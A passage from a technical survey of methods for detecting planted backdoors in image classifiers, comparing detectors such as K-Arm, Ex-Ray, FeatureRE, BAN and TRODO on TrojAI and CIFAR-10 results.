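Most of the results so far come from models that the detector's developers trained or chose. The TrojAI programme's test was harder because competing teams submitted finished programs and never saw the models used to score them. According to Reese and colleagues, false alarms on clean models were a major problem throughout the programme.

### Models with hidden labels

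The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds. For each round, NIST and its partners trained a collection of models, about half of them with a backdoor. They published some of these models with labels so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest secret. A team could submit a detector about twice a day, and NIST ran it on the secret test models without a network connection. A separate, secret holdout set showed whether a team had merely tuned its detector to the test models through repeated submissions.

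The organisers made 19,264 models over the whole programme, for many kinds of task. About 6,500 of them were for the five rounds on detecting backdoors in image classifiers.

In the early rounds, each image showed an object such as a traffic sign in front of a street scene. Some triggers were coloured polygons on the sign or in the background. Others were colour filters, like those in photo-sharing apps, that gave the entire image a tint such as sepia. A model could have up to four triggers. Some triggers worked on images of every class, while others worked only on one source class, at one location or in one colour.

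NIST scored the submissions by cross-entropy and AUC. A detector that gives every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so a useful detector should score lower.

### Results by round and team

The table gives the AUC and then the cross-entropy for three teams that used trigger inversion. Purdue University, the research institute SRI International and Indiana University Bloomington each led one team. The last two rows cover object detection, in which a model draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each one.

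| Round | Test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| September 2022 | 216 | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 / 0.17 | – | – |
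| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 / 0.28 | – | – |

Purdue's AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 in the first four rounds. SRI, whose methods include the topological prior, scored close to that or slightly higher. With this many test models, an AUC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.02 to 0.03, so the small differences between Purdue and SRI mean little, but the gap to Indiana is much too large to be chance.

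Indiana's cross-entropy of 6.19 in August 2020 is about nine times that of guessing, although its AUC of 0.71 is clearly better than guessing. Extreme confidence in wrong answers can produce this combination. A detector that assigns the correct answer a probability of one in a billion gets a cross-entropy of 20.7 for that model, so doing this on 30% of the models is enough for an average of 6.2.

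Detectors that did well in one round didn't always do well in another. The organisers later ran detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on the models from the other two rounds. Purdue's August 2020 detectors did well on their own round's models but poorly on the February 2021 models. Its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably on the December 2020 models, whereas SRI's February 2021 detectors did poorly on both earlier sets. In the February 2021 round, scores on the test and holdout models were similar, so repeated submissions don't seem to have inflated the results. Still, detectors will probably do worse than the table shows on models that differ from those in the round.

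### Spending the search on promising classes

Purdue's team developed K-Arm to reduce the computing time of Neural Cleanse. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a fixed number of plays among several slot machines without knowing which pays best. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) treats each class as a machine and a short stretch of the search for that class's patch as a play.

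After a first round of searching for a patch for every class, K-Arm continues with one class at a time. It favours classes whose patch is already small or is shrinking quickly, because a planted trigger is usually easier to optimise than a patch for a clean class. Suppose the patch for one class has shrunk from 400 to 390 pixels and the patch for another from 600 to 450. Choosing by size alone would favour the first class, but the second patch is shrinking 15 times as fast and may soon be smaller.

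The choice is partly random, so a class with a large patch in the early rounds can still be chosen later. Reese and colleagues show two TrojAI models as examples. In one, the target class had the smallest patch after the first round. In the other, the target's patch was larger than those of many other classes until the fifth round, and became the smallest only later. A program that dropped every class with a large patch after the first round would have missed the second backdoor.

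K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons to find any that push images towards one class. Accuracy improved only slightly, as one would expect, because K-Arm changes the order of the searches but still relies on patch size to recognise a backdoor.

Purdue used a similar idea for object detection in ODSCAN. Searching for a trigger is slow in this setting because an image can contain many objects, each a possible place for the trigger, and the model evaluates far more boxes than it finally draws. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model in August 2022, but scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN first optimises a patch against all boxes for a few steps, then continues only with the boxes that respond most strongly. This cut the time to a few hundred seconds. A customised version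 reached an AUC of 0.96 in August 2022, and ODSCAN itself reached 0.93 in February 2023.

ODSCAN also restricts the patch to a polygon whose corners the search can move. Purdue's team argues that patches are the realistic trigger here, because someone can stick a patch on a physical object but can't easily change the colours of a whole scene. This is a good reason to expect a patch, but not specifically a polygon. The organisers used polygon triggers, so part of ODSCAN's success may come from searching for the same shape the test used.

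### Where trigger inversion worked

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. It achieved acceptable scores in more than half of the TrojAI rounds, including those on text and other kinds of data. They say its main weakness is that it assumes a trigger is consistent and has a small effect on the network's internal features. It also works less well when one target class has several triggers or when triggers look like ordinary image content, and it needs a lot of computing time.

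The main alternative was weight analysis, which trains a classifier on the weights of reference models. The table compares the AUC of trigger inversion with that of a linear classifier on the weights.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Linear classifier on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

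Weight analysis clearly won on image classifiers in September 2022, tied in the first object detection round and did no better than chance in the second, in February 2023. Reese and colleagues say it works best when the organisers start from a public model and train it further, because a detector can then examine how the weights have changed. But the object detection rounds also used such models, so this can't explain the February failure. A more likely reason is that the February round mixed several datasets and architectures and provided only 121 labelled models. Another detector, which used summary statistics of the weights, reached 0.75 in the same round, still far below trigger inversion.

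In the September 2022 round, the organisers analysed 96 detectors from six teams and found that accuracy on backdoored models fell by more than 20% when none of a model's triggers was a colour filter. They concluded that triggers that change the whole image are easier to detect than subtle local ones. The result doesn't show that trigger inversion handles filters well, even though it seems to contradict the idea that compact triggers are easier to detect, because some of the 96 detectors analyse weights and don't search for a patch.

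Model architecture made little difference to the detectors in most image rounds, but the number of classes mattered in September 2022. Mean accuracy was 76% for models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% for models with 15 or more. Detectors that compare the classes within a model are at a disadvantage when it has few classes, but the analysis doesn't separate these detectors from the rest.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

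The most common false alarm comes from a clean model that already assigns most images to one class when a small patch is added. A search for a small patch finds it but can't show whether someone planted it. Such patches are called natural triggers, and the weaknesses they exploit are called natural backdoors.

Ordinary training can produce them because it only rewards correct answers on the training images. If a network learns that a certain texture or shape is strong evidence for a class, an optimiser can fit that evidence into a small patch. Suppose a picture of a truck gives the truck class a score of 12 and the dog class a score of 2, and every detail that resembles a dog's nose adds 3 to the dog score. A patch with four such details raises the dog score to 14, so the model classifies the picture as a dog. No training image showed a truck with these details, so training did not discourage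 this answer.

A network can also learn the wrong evidence from its training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of pictures in which cows always stand on grass. A network trained on them may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of grass could then affect how it classifies other images.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested how strong such a patch can be in a pre-trained ImageNet classifier whose training data and procedure nobody had manipulated. A patch that changed about as many pixels as a 22 by 22 square, or about 1% of an image at the usual size of 224 by 224, made the classifier assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The patch changed only a fifth as many pixels as the trigger in a deliberately backdoored model, and the paper concludes that the natural backdoor is easier to exploit.

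This comparison exaggerates the problem for detection. The natural patch came from a search for a small patch, while whoever made the planted trigger chose its size. A search on the backdoored model might also have found a patch much smaller than the planted trigger, as Neural Cleanse often did. Still, the experiment shows that a small patch with a success rate above 90% isn't proof of tampering.

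A detector that compares classes raises a false alarm on a natural backdoor only if one clean class is much easier to reach than the others. This probably explains the clean classes that Neural Cleanse flagged in its first experiments. If small patches exist for most clean classes, the detector may instead miss a real backdoor.

Natural backdoors can also affect the whole image. *DECK* (2022) found many of these in clean TrojAI models and concluded that they make clean models indistinguishable from backdoored ones. This is too strong as a general claim, since the best teams reached AUCs of around 0.9 in the image rounds. *DECK* proposes training published models further so that it takes a larger perturbation to move an image from one class to another. A planted backdoor would then stand out because it needs an unusually small one. This requires the publisher's cooperation and doesn't help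 a user who has already downloaded an untreated model.

The TrojAI organisers tried to reduce the problem by making their models accurate and robust. They used adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to fool it. Reese and colleagues say that natural triggers were common in models trained without it, such as those of August 2020. In the object detection round of August 2022, however, the strength of adversarial training did not noticeably affect detection accuracy. That analysis covered only detectors that had met a minimum score, and the teams had been building filters against false alarms, so it doesn't show that adversarial training is useless.

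A false alarm on a clean model can still point to a real weakness, as Wang and colleagues argued about the clean classes they flagged. But it does not show that someone tampered with the model, so a user would be wrong to reject a supplier because of it.

### Ex-Ray: comparing a patch with the target class

*EX-RAY* (2021), another method from Purdue's team, is meant to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones after a scanner has found a patch. It relies on the idea that a natural trigger works by imitating the target class. A patch that makes the model classify images as dogs is probably natural if it works because it contains dog features, and probably planted if it has little in common with dogs.

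Ex-Ray makes the comparison inside the network, at a layer whose neurons respond to abstract features. Let V be the original class of some images and T the class to which the patch sends them, and let a(V) and a(T) be the neurons' activations on clean images of each class. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping the activations also swaps the classes:

(1 − M) · a(V) + M · a(T) gives class T

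(1 − M) · a(T) + M · a(V) gives class V

Here M is 1 for the neurons in the set and 0 for all others. The formula has the same form as the one for stamping a trigger on an image, but it replaces activations instead of pixels. The selected neurons represent the natural difference between the two classes. For two traffic signs that differ only in their symbol, these should be the neurons that respond to the symbols.

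Ex-Ray then repeats the search with clean images of V and the same images with the patch added, to find the neurons through which the patch works. If these overlap substantially with the neurons that separate V from T, Ex-Ray treats the patch as natural and cancels the alarm. For example, if V and T naturally differ in neurons 3, 8, 21 and 40, a patch that works through 3, 8 and 40 looks natural, but one that works through 15 and 62 looks planted.

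The check also allows a scanner to look for larger triggers. ABS normally limits the size of the patches it considers. Raising this limit lets it find large and complex triggers but also produces many false alarms, which Ex-Ray can then remove. *EX-RAY* reports three tests of this combination. In the first two, the combination detected all five backdoored models each time and wrongly flagged four and three of 20 clean ones. In the third, which used a hidden-trigger attack, it detected five of six backdoored models and wrongly flagged three of 17 clean ones. The false alarm rate after filtering was between 15% and 20%.

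Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved overall accuracy by 17% to 41% for ABS, 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2% to 15% for a scanner from SRI. Ex-Ray can only cancel alarms, so any gain must come from clean models, and every backdoor it wrongly dismisses reduces the gain. If the 25% for Neural Cleanse means percentage points and half the models were clean, Ex-Ray must have cancelled false alarms on at least half of the clean models.

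How often Ex-Ray misses real backdoors is harder to judge from these figures. The one miss in the hidden-trigger test is too little evidence to estimate a rate, and it could have been the scanner's error instead of Ex-Ray's. In principle, Ex-Ray will classify a planted trigger as natural if it shares many features with its target class. It can also miss a real backdoor if the scanner found a natural patch for the target class instead of the planted trigger. False alarms also remain possible, because a patch of adversarial noise in a clean model may not resemble the target class and would then look planted.

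### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

About half of the TrojAI models had a backdoor. The share among models that people actually download is unknown but probably much lower, and this changes how much an alarm means. If d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and s the share of models with a backdoor, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

d · s / (d · s + f · (1 − s))

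Suppose a detector finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. In a test where half of the models have a backdoor, 90% of its alarms are correct. Now suppose an organisation scans 10,000 models, of which 1% have a backdoor.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or 8.3%, are correct. Finding every backdoor would raise that share to 9.2%, while reducing the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

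A filter like Ex-Ray can therefore be worth using even if it causes some backdoors to be missed. If a filter cancelled 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct ones, the organisation would have 279 alarms to investigate instead of 1,080, and 29% of them would be correct. It would also accept 19 backdoored models as clean instead of 10. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the effort of an investigation compares with the harm from using a backdoored model.

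## Triggers that are not compact, and detectors that drop the assumption

Detectors that look for small patches can also mistake a backdoored model for a clean one. This is most likely when the trigger isn't compact. Some triggers cover the whole image faintly, some warp it slightly, and some take a different form in every image. Several newer detectors therefore look for the backdoor in the network's internal features, weights or scores, and make no assumption about the area a trigger covers.

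### What a mask search returns for these triggers

A blended trigger is a noise pattern or a second picture mixed faintly into the whole image. The stamping formula describes it exactly if the mask has the same small value at every pixel. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, mixed random noise into CIFAR-10 images at a strength of 0.2. A mask of 0.2 over all 1,024 pixels has an L1 norm of about 205, while the 3 by 3 patch in their other models has a norm of 9. In the clean CIFAR-10 network that Tao and colleagues measured, the average mask had a norm of 53.5. If the search recovered the whole blended pattern, the target class would have an unusually large norm, and Neural Cleanse would miss it because it flags only unusually small ones.

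The penalty on the mask pushes the search towards a smaller patch with the same effect, such as a few strongly coloured pixels that resemble part of the noise. The target class still stands out if the network responds to part of the pattern, because a small patch is then enough. But if the network responds only to the whole pattern, the search can exploit only ordinary weaknesses, and the patch is about the same size as for clean classes.

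A warping trigger, such as WaNet, shifts pixels slightly so that shapes bend. No fixed mask and pattern can describe this. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.5 in two images, and the warp replaces it with its neighbour's value, which is 0.2 in one image and 0.9 in the other. The warped pixel then differs between the images, whereas stamping a fixed pattern would give it the same value in both. The shortcut argument behind Neural Cleanse no longer applies, because the trigger isn't one of the patches that the search can produce. The target class stands out only if the network has learned something a small patch can imitate, such as the curly lines that Tao and colleagues describe.

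The pattern of an image-specific trigger depends on the image, and a pattern that works on one image may fail on another. A mask search optimises one patch for all images together, so it assumes that one pattern works on all of them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*, name this as one of the two assumptions of the standard search, alongside small size. Even if every pattern is small and in one piece, the search has no common pattern to find, so its patch for the target class tends to be as large as the patches for clean classes.

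Colour filters and quantisation triggers, which reduce the number of colour levels, also change each pixel in a way that depends on the image, so a fixed pattern can only approximate them.

### Scores by type of trigger

Xu and colleagues trained 60 clean CIFAR-10 models and 60 backdoored ones for each type of trigger, divided equally among three architectures. The table shows how many models each detector flagged. Unicorn is a trigger inversion method that can search other representations of an image as well as its pixels. The next sections explain FeatureRE, BTI-DBF and BAN.

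| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | Unicorn | BTI-DBF, modified | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch | 56 | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended noise | 59 | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 34 | 27 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Image-specific | 0 | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Quantisation | 9 | 11 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse and TABOR detected nearly all the patch and blended triggers with no false alarms. In these models, a small pattern could evidently substitute for the blended noise. The two detectors found about half of the warping triggers and none of the image-specific ones.

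FeatureRE and Unicorn did better on the difficult triggers but worse on patches, and they flagged many clean models. Some of this may be due to the settings. Xu and colleagues adjusted the settings of both detectors after finding that FeatureRE's defaults didn't work even for patch triggers and that Unicorn's defaults flagged every model.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) report better results for FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, the paper that introduced it. They tested it on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and 20 backdoored ones for each type of trigger.

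| Trigger | ABS | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Colour filter | 13 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 11 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Image-specific | 3 | 3 | 2 | 19 |

The two groups agree that searching for a fixed patch reliably detects patch triggers but rarely detects image-specific ones. They disagree about how well FeatureRE works.

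The results for Neural Cleanse also vary between groups. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared it with their own detector, A2P, on 60 backdoored models for each dataset and trigger. Each cell gives the percentage that Neural Cleanse detected, then the percentage that A2P detected.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 90 / 97 | 100 / 98 | 63 / 73 |
| Large square | 73 / 93 | 92 / 93 | 18 / 48 |
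| Blended, less transparent | 97 / 98 | 92 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Blended, more transparent | 58 / 98 | 93 / 100 | 80 / 98 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 87 / 90 | 40 / 88 | 72 / 78 |
| Image-specific | 20 / 37 | 67 / 74 | 7 / 13 |

Neural Cleanse detected 67% of the image-specific backdoors on GTSRB here, but none of the 20 that Xu and colleagues tested on the same dataset. A trigger's type therefore doesn't fully determine whether a patch search will find it. The weaker results on large squares are consistent with the size limit of Neural Cleanse on GTSRB.

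A2P tests regions of different sizes. It first adds a faint perturbation to the whole image to cause misclassification into any wrong class, and checks whether the errors concentrate on one class. It then repeatedly halves the region, keeping the pixels with the largest gradients and allowing stronger changes as the region shrinks, until it covers less than 3% of the image. A2P flags the model if the anomaly index exceeds a threshold at any stage. This works well on blended patterns and large squares, but the threshold varied by dataset, from 3.5 on CIFAR-10 to 6.5 on GTSRB and 10 on Tiny ImageNet, so an inspector with a single suspect model would struggle to choose one.

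### A shared direction in the features: FeatureRE

The minimum-norm detector and CLIP-Inspector do not limit the trigger's area, but both search for a single faint change that works on many images. FeatureRE allows the change to differ between images and searches for its common effect inside the network.

The last convolutional layer of a classifier turns an image into a set of feature values, which the rest of the network converts into class scores. Wang, Mei and colleagues examined models with six kinds of backdoor. When the trigger was present, a small group of these features had nearly the same values whatever else the image showed. Suppose two clean images have the features (2, 0, 5) and (7, 1, 3). With the trigger, they might have (2, 9, 5) and (7, 9, 3). The first and third values still depend on the image, but the second is always 9. The features of all images with the trigger then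 lie in one plane, or a hyperplane when there are more features, and the trigger moves those of clean images towards it in a shared direction.

To find this plane, FeatureRE optimises a change to the image and a mask m over the features together. If a is the feature vector of a clean image, it minimises the cross-entropy for the suspected target class when the rest of the network receives

(1 − m) · a + m · t

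This is the stamping formula applied to features. The vector t contains the altered images' average feature values inside the mask. A U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, produces the altered images, so it can learn a warp or a different pattern for each image.

The search requires the altered image to resemble the original, the selected features to vary little between altered images, and the mask to cover at most 5% of the features. FeatureRE therefore still assumes a form of compactness, but in the features instead of the pixels. It flags the model if the recovered trigger's success rate exceeds 80%.

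In the tests by Wang, Mei and colleagues, accuracy averaged 93% and stayed at 90% or above when they varied each limit separately. Tighter limits caused more missed backdoors, and looser limits caused more false alarms. Accuracy also fell sharply with fewer than ten clean images per class. A natural backdoor in a clean model can probably pass the 80% threshold too, which would help explain the ten false alarms that Xu and colleagues recorded.

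FeatureRE is also slow when there are many classes. Xu and colleagues report that it took more than two hours per class on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, or over 400 hours for one model.

### Separating normal from backdoor features: BTI-DBF and BAN

BTI-DBF, from 2024, avoids a separate search for each class by dividing the features into normal ones and backdoor ones. Let g(x) be the features of a clean image x, h the final layer and y the correct class. The first step looks for a feature mask m that minimises

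loss(y, h(m · g(x))) − loss(y, h((1 − m) · g(x)))

BTI-DBF selects features that should be enough for a correct answer, while the remaining ones should lead to a wrong answer. It treats the remaining features as the backdoor's, then trains a network to alter images so that the selected features stay the same and the backdoor features change as much as possible.

Xu and colleagues found that the first step can appear to separate two groups of features when one group is nearly empty. This happens when the mask selects almost every feature. The first loss is then low because almost nothing is missing, and the second is high because the final layer receives almost only zeros. If that layer gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the second loss is 2.30, which is the value they measured in one example where the mask's norm was 8,189 out of a possible 8,192.

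In tests by the developers of a competing detector, the original BTI-DBF detected only 5 of 20 patch backdoors, none of 20 with blended noise and 7 of 20 with warps, but 39 of 40 with image-specific or quantisation triggers. With an added penalty on the mask's L1 norm, it detected between 18 and 20 of each type. The gain was less clear on Tiny ImageNet, where the modified version detected six of ten warps instead of four, but eight image-specific triggers instead of nine.

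That competitor, BAN, uses the same penalised mask but first disturbs the network's weights. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ to cause as many errors as possible on clean images, within a limit of 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The errors spread over many classes in a clean model, but in a backdoored model the disturbance tends to activate the same neurons as the trigger, so the network assigns many images to the target class.

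The effect varied between runs, so BAN also applies the mask 1 − m, which keeps only the features that the first step assigned to the backdoor. The statistic is the share of clean images that the disturbed and masked network assigns to one class. In an example with a small network, a clean model assigned 419 of 5,000 images to that class, and a backdoored model assigned 3,607. An even split among ten classes would be 500.

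BAN detected 290 of the 300 backdoored models in the main CIFAR-10 comparison and all 40 trained on Tiny ImageNet and the 200-class ImageNet subset. It flagged none of the 80 clean models in these tests, though its actual false alarm rate could still be almost 4%. On CIFAR-10 it took 56 seconds per ResNet model, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF. It also found all 20 backdoors with an image-specific trigger limited to one source class, which Neural Cleanse, TABOR, FeatureRE and Unicorn all missed.

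BAN did worst on blended noise, where it detected 55 of 60, four fewer than Neural Cleanse. The weight of its mask penalty is a more serious concern, because a small change in the weight can evidently produce a very different division of the features. In an example on CIFAR-10, the mask's norm was 7,898 with a weight of 0.7 and 597 with a weight of 0.8. Xu and colleagues used 0.75. They choose the weight from the norm, so the inspector doesn't need a known backdoor to set it.

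Xu and colleagues say that feature-based detectors do worse on patches because a patch's backdoor features are less distinct. This may be right, but the losses from the leftover features are weak evidence for it. With the penalised mask, these losses were 0.26 for a patch trigger, 2.34 for a warp and 2.25 for an image-specific trigger. The last two are close to the 2.30 that an empty set of features would give, and the masks had selected 90% and 96% of the features. Only the quantisation trigger, at 2.80, is clearly above 2.30.

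### Score margins and unfamiliar images: MM-BD and TRODO

MM-BD doesn't look for a trigger or divide the features. For each class c, it searches for the image x that gives the largest margin between that class and its strongest rival:

margin(c) = max over x of [f(c, x) − max f(k, x)], with k ≠ c

Here f is the class score. The search can use any image, so the formula doesn't depend on the trigger's shape. MM-BD flags the model if one class has an unusually large margin. This works only if the backdoor raises the target class's margin above the others, which may not happen in the vision transformers where Hussein and colleagues found MM-BD weak.

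*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* reports that MM-BD's average accuracy over five datasets fell from 79.3% when every source class had the same target to 48.7% when each source class had its own, which leaves no single class to stand out. On the TrojAI image rounds, its accuracy was 69% and 73% in the two earliest and between 51% and 56% in the four later ones.

TRODO, the detector that the same paper introduces, avoids the comparison between classes by perturbing images that belong to none of them. If p(x) is the probability of the most likely class for such an image, the statistic is

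S = average of [p(x + v) − p(x)], with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε

and v chosen separately for each image to raise p. TRODO uses a separate clean model to set ε, so that the average probability on that model rises to about 0.5. In a ten-class clean model, the perturbation might raise it from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives S = 0.4. If the same amount of perturbation raises it to 0.8 in the suspect model, S is 0.7. A higher S is more suspicious, and the clean model also supplies the threshold.

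TRODO can use a few clean images, which it distorts heavily to make them unfamiliar. With them, its accuracy averaged 90.7% for backdoors with one target and 87.5% for those with several. Without any images from the user's task, accuracy was about 79% for both. On models that had undergone adversarial training, it was 87.3% for backdoors with one target.

The comparison with older detectors is hard to interpret. Half of the models in each setting were clean, so a detector that labels every model clean should score 50%. Neural Cleanse scored 23.1% on backdoors with several targets. Either this figure covers only backdoored models, or the detector misclassified most of the clean ones, which would suggest it was poorly configured.

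The public TrojAI models provide a more useful comparison:

| TrojAI round | K-Arm | MM-BD | TRODO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3% | 68.8% | 86.2% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 52.6% | 77.2% |
| 4 | 82.0% | 54.1% | 82.8% |
| 11 | – | 51.3% | 61.3% |

K-Arm, which still uses the size of each class's patch as evidence, was more accurate than TRODO in three of the five rounds where both have a result, and slightly less accurate in the other two. Dropping spatial evidence therefore did not clearly improve accuracy on these models, whose triggers included colour filters as well as polygons. It did save time, since TRODO took 107 to 194 seconds per model and K-Arm took 262 to 1,743.

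TRODO's accuracy also depends on the choice of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10 models, it was 96.8% with STL-10 photographs but 78.7% with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. Accuracy also depends on the confidence level used to set ε, which is 0.5 by default. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.0% at 0.5, but 85.6% at 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.6. The default gave the best result on four of the five datasets, so it may work less well on a new dataset.

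*DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a detector that searches over families of triggers by querying the model, so it doesn't need access to the weights. The search can include patterns that aren't compact, but the detector may miss triggers from families left out of the search.

Models trained to evade a known detector can weaken or defeat it. In tests by the detectors' own developers, such models reduced FeatureRE's accuracy from 98% to 65% and TRODO's from 87.5% to 75.9%.

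### Traces of triggers that are hard to see

These detectors rely on the backdoor leaving a trace somewhere in the network even when the trigger is almost invisible. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with BAN, measured such traces for ten attacks on four datasets. The measurements covered how much the trigger changed the image, how clearly images with the trigger separated from clean ones in the network's features, and how strongly the backdoor depended on particular channels.

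The table gives the average rank of five attacks in each respect, from 0 for the smallest trace to 1 for the largest.

| Trigger | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Quantisation | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

The quantisation trigger changed the image least but left about as large a trace in the features and weights as a visible patch. Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and share of poisoned data, the size of the trace in the image had a correlation of −0.11 with its size in the features and −0.24 with its size in the weights. Triggers that were hard to see were therefore no harder to find inside the network, and perhaps slightly easier. No attack left the smallest trace in all three places.

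However, nearly all these measurements require the trigger or the poisoned images, which an inspector may not have. Tajalli and colleagues list only one that needs just the model's weights, an upper limit on how strongly a channel can amplify its input. On CIFAR-10, the highest value was 6.09 in the clean model, 6.33 with a warp trigger, 6.59 with a patch and 9.42 with quantisation. Retraining the same kind of model typically changed this measure by about 17%, or roughly 1.0 here, and only the quantisation backdoor differs from the clean model by more than that.

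A less successful backdoor also leaves a smaller trace. Across the original warp model and four retrained versions, the attack's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the two models with the lowest rates had the smallest traces. A small trace can therefore mean that the attack partly failed, not that the attacker hid it well. The results for features carried over only partly to vision transformers, and the channel measurements don't apply to them.

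### What the inspector gives up

A patch search produces a patch that the inspector can examine. A white square in the corner of every image suggests a planted trigger, while a patch that resembles its target class suggests a natural one. Ex-Ray automates this distinction. The altered images from FeatureRE and BTI-DBF provide some of this evidence, although a slight warp is hard to judge by eye. BAN identifies a suspicious class but shows no trigger, and TRODO gives only a score for the whole model. If either flags a clean model, the inspector has little evidence to reveal the mistake.

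Repairing a model, by contrast, doesn't require a visible trigger. Xu and colleagues retrained models to give correct answers while BAN disturbed their weights. Across five types of trigger, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.3% to 2.2% and accuracy on clean images from 93.8% to 92.4%. Ordinary retraining on clean images left the attack success rate at 38.8% and had almost no effect against blended noise.

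Losing the simple test matters more, because anyone can understand why an exceptionally small patch is suspicious. FeatureRE replaces the comparison of patch sizes with limits on three quantities and a success threshold. BAN instead uses a limit on the perturbation and a sensitive mask penalty, and TRODO uses a second, clean model and a suitable set of unfamiliar images. MM-BD remains simple, but its results depend heavily on the collection of models.

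This trade-off is worthwhile for image-specific triggers, because a patch search usually finds nothing. The newer methods offer much less for patch triggers. BAN detected only three more of the 60 patch backdoors than Neural Cleanse did, and neither raised a false alarm on the 60 clean models in that test. Someone worried about stickers in front of a camera would gain little accuracy from BAN and lose the picture of the suspected sticker.
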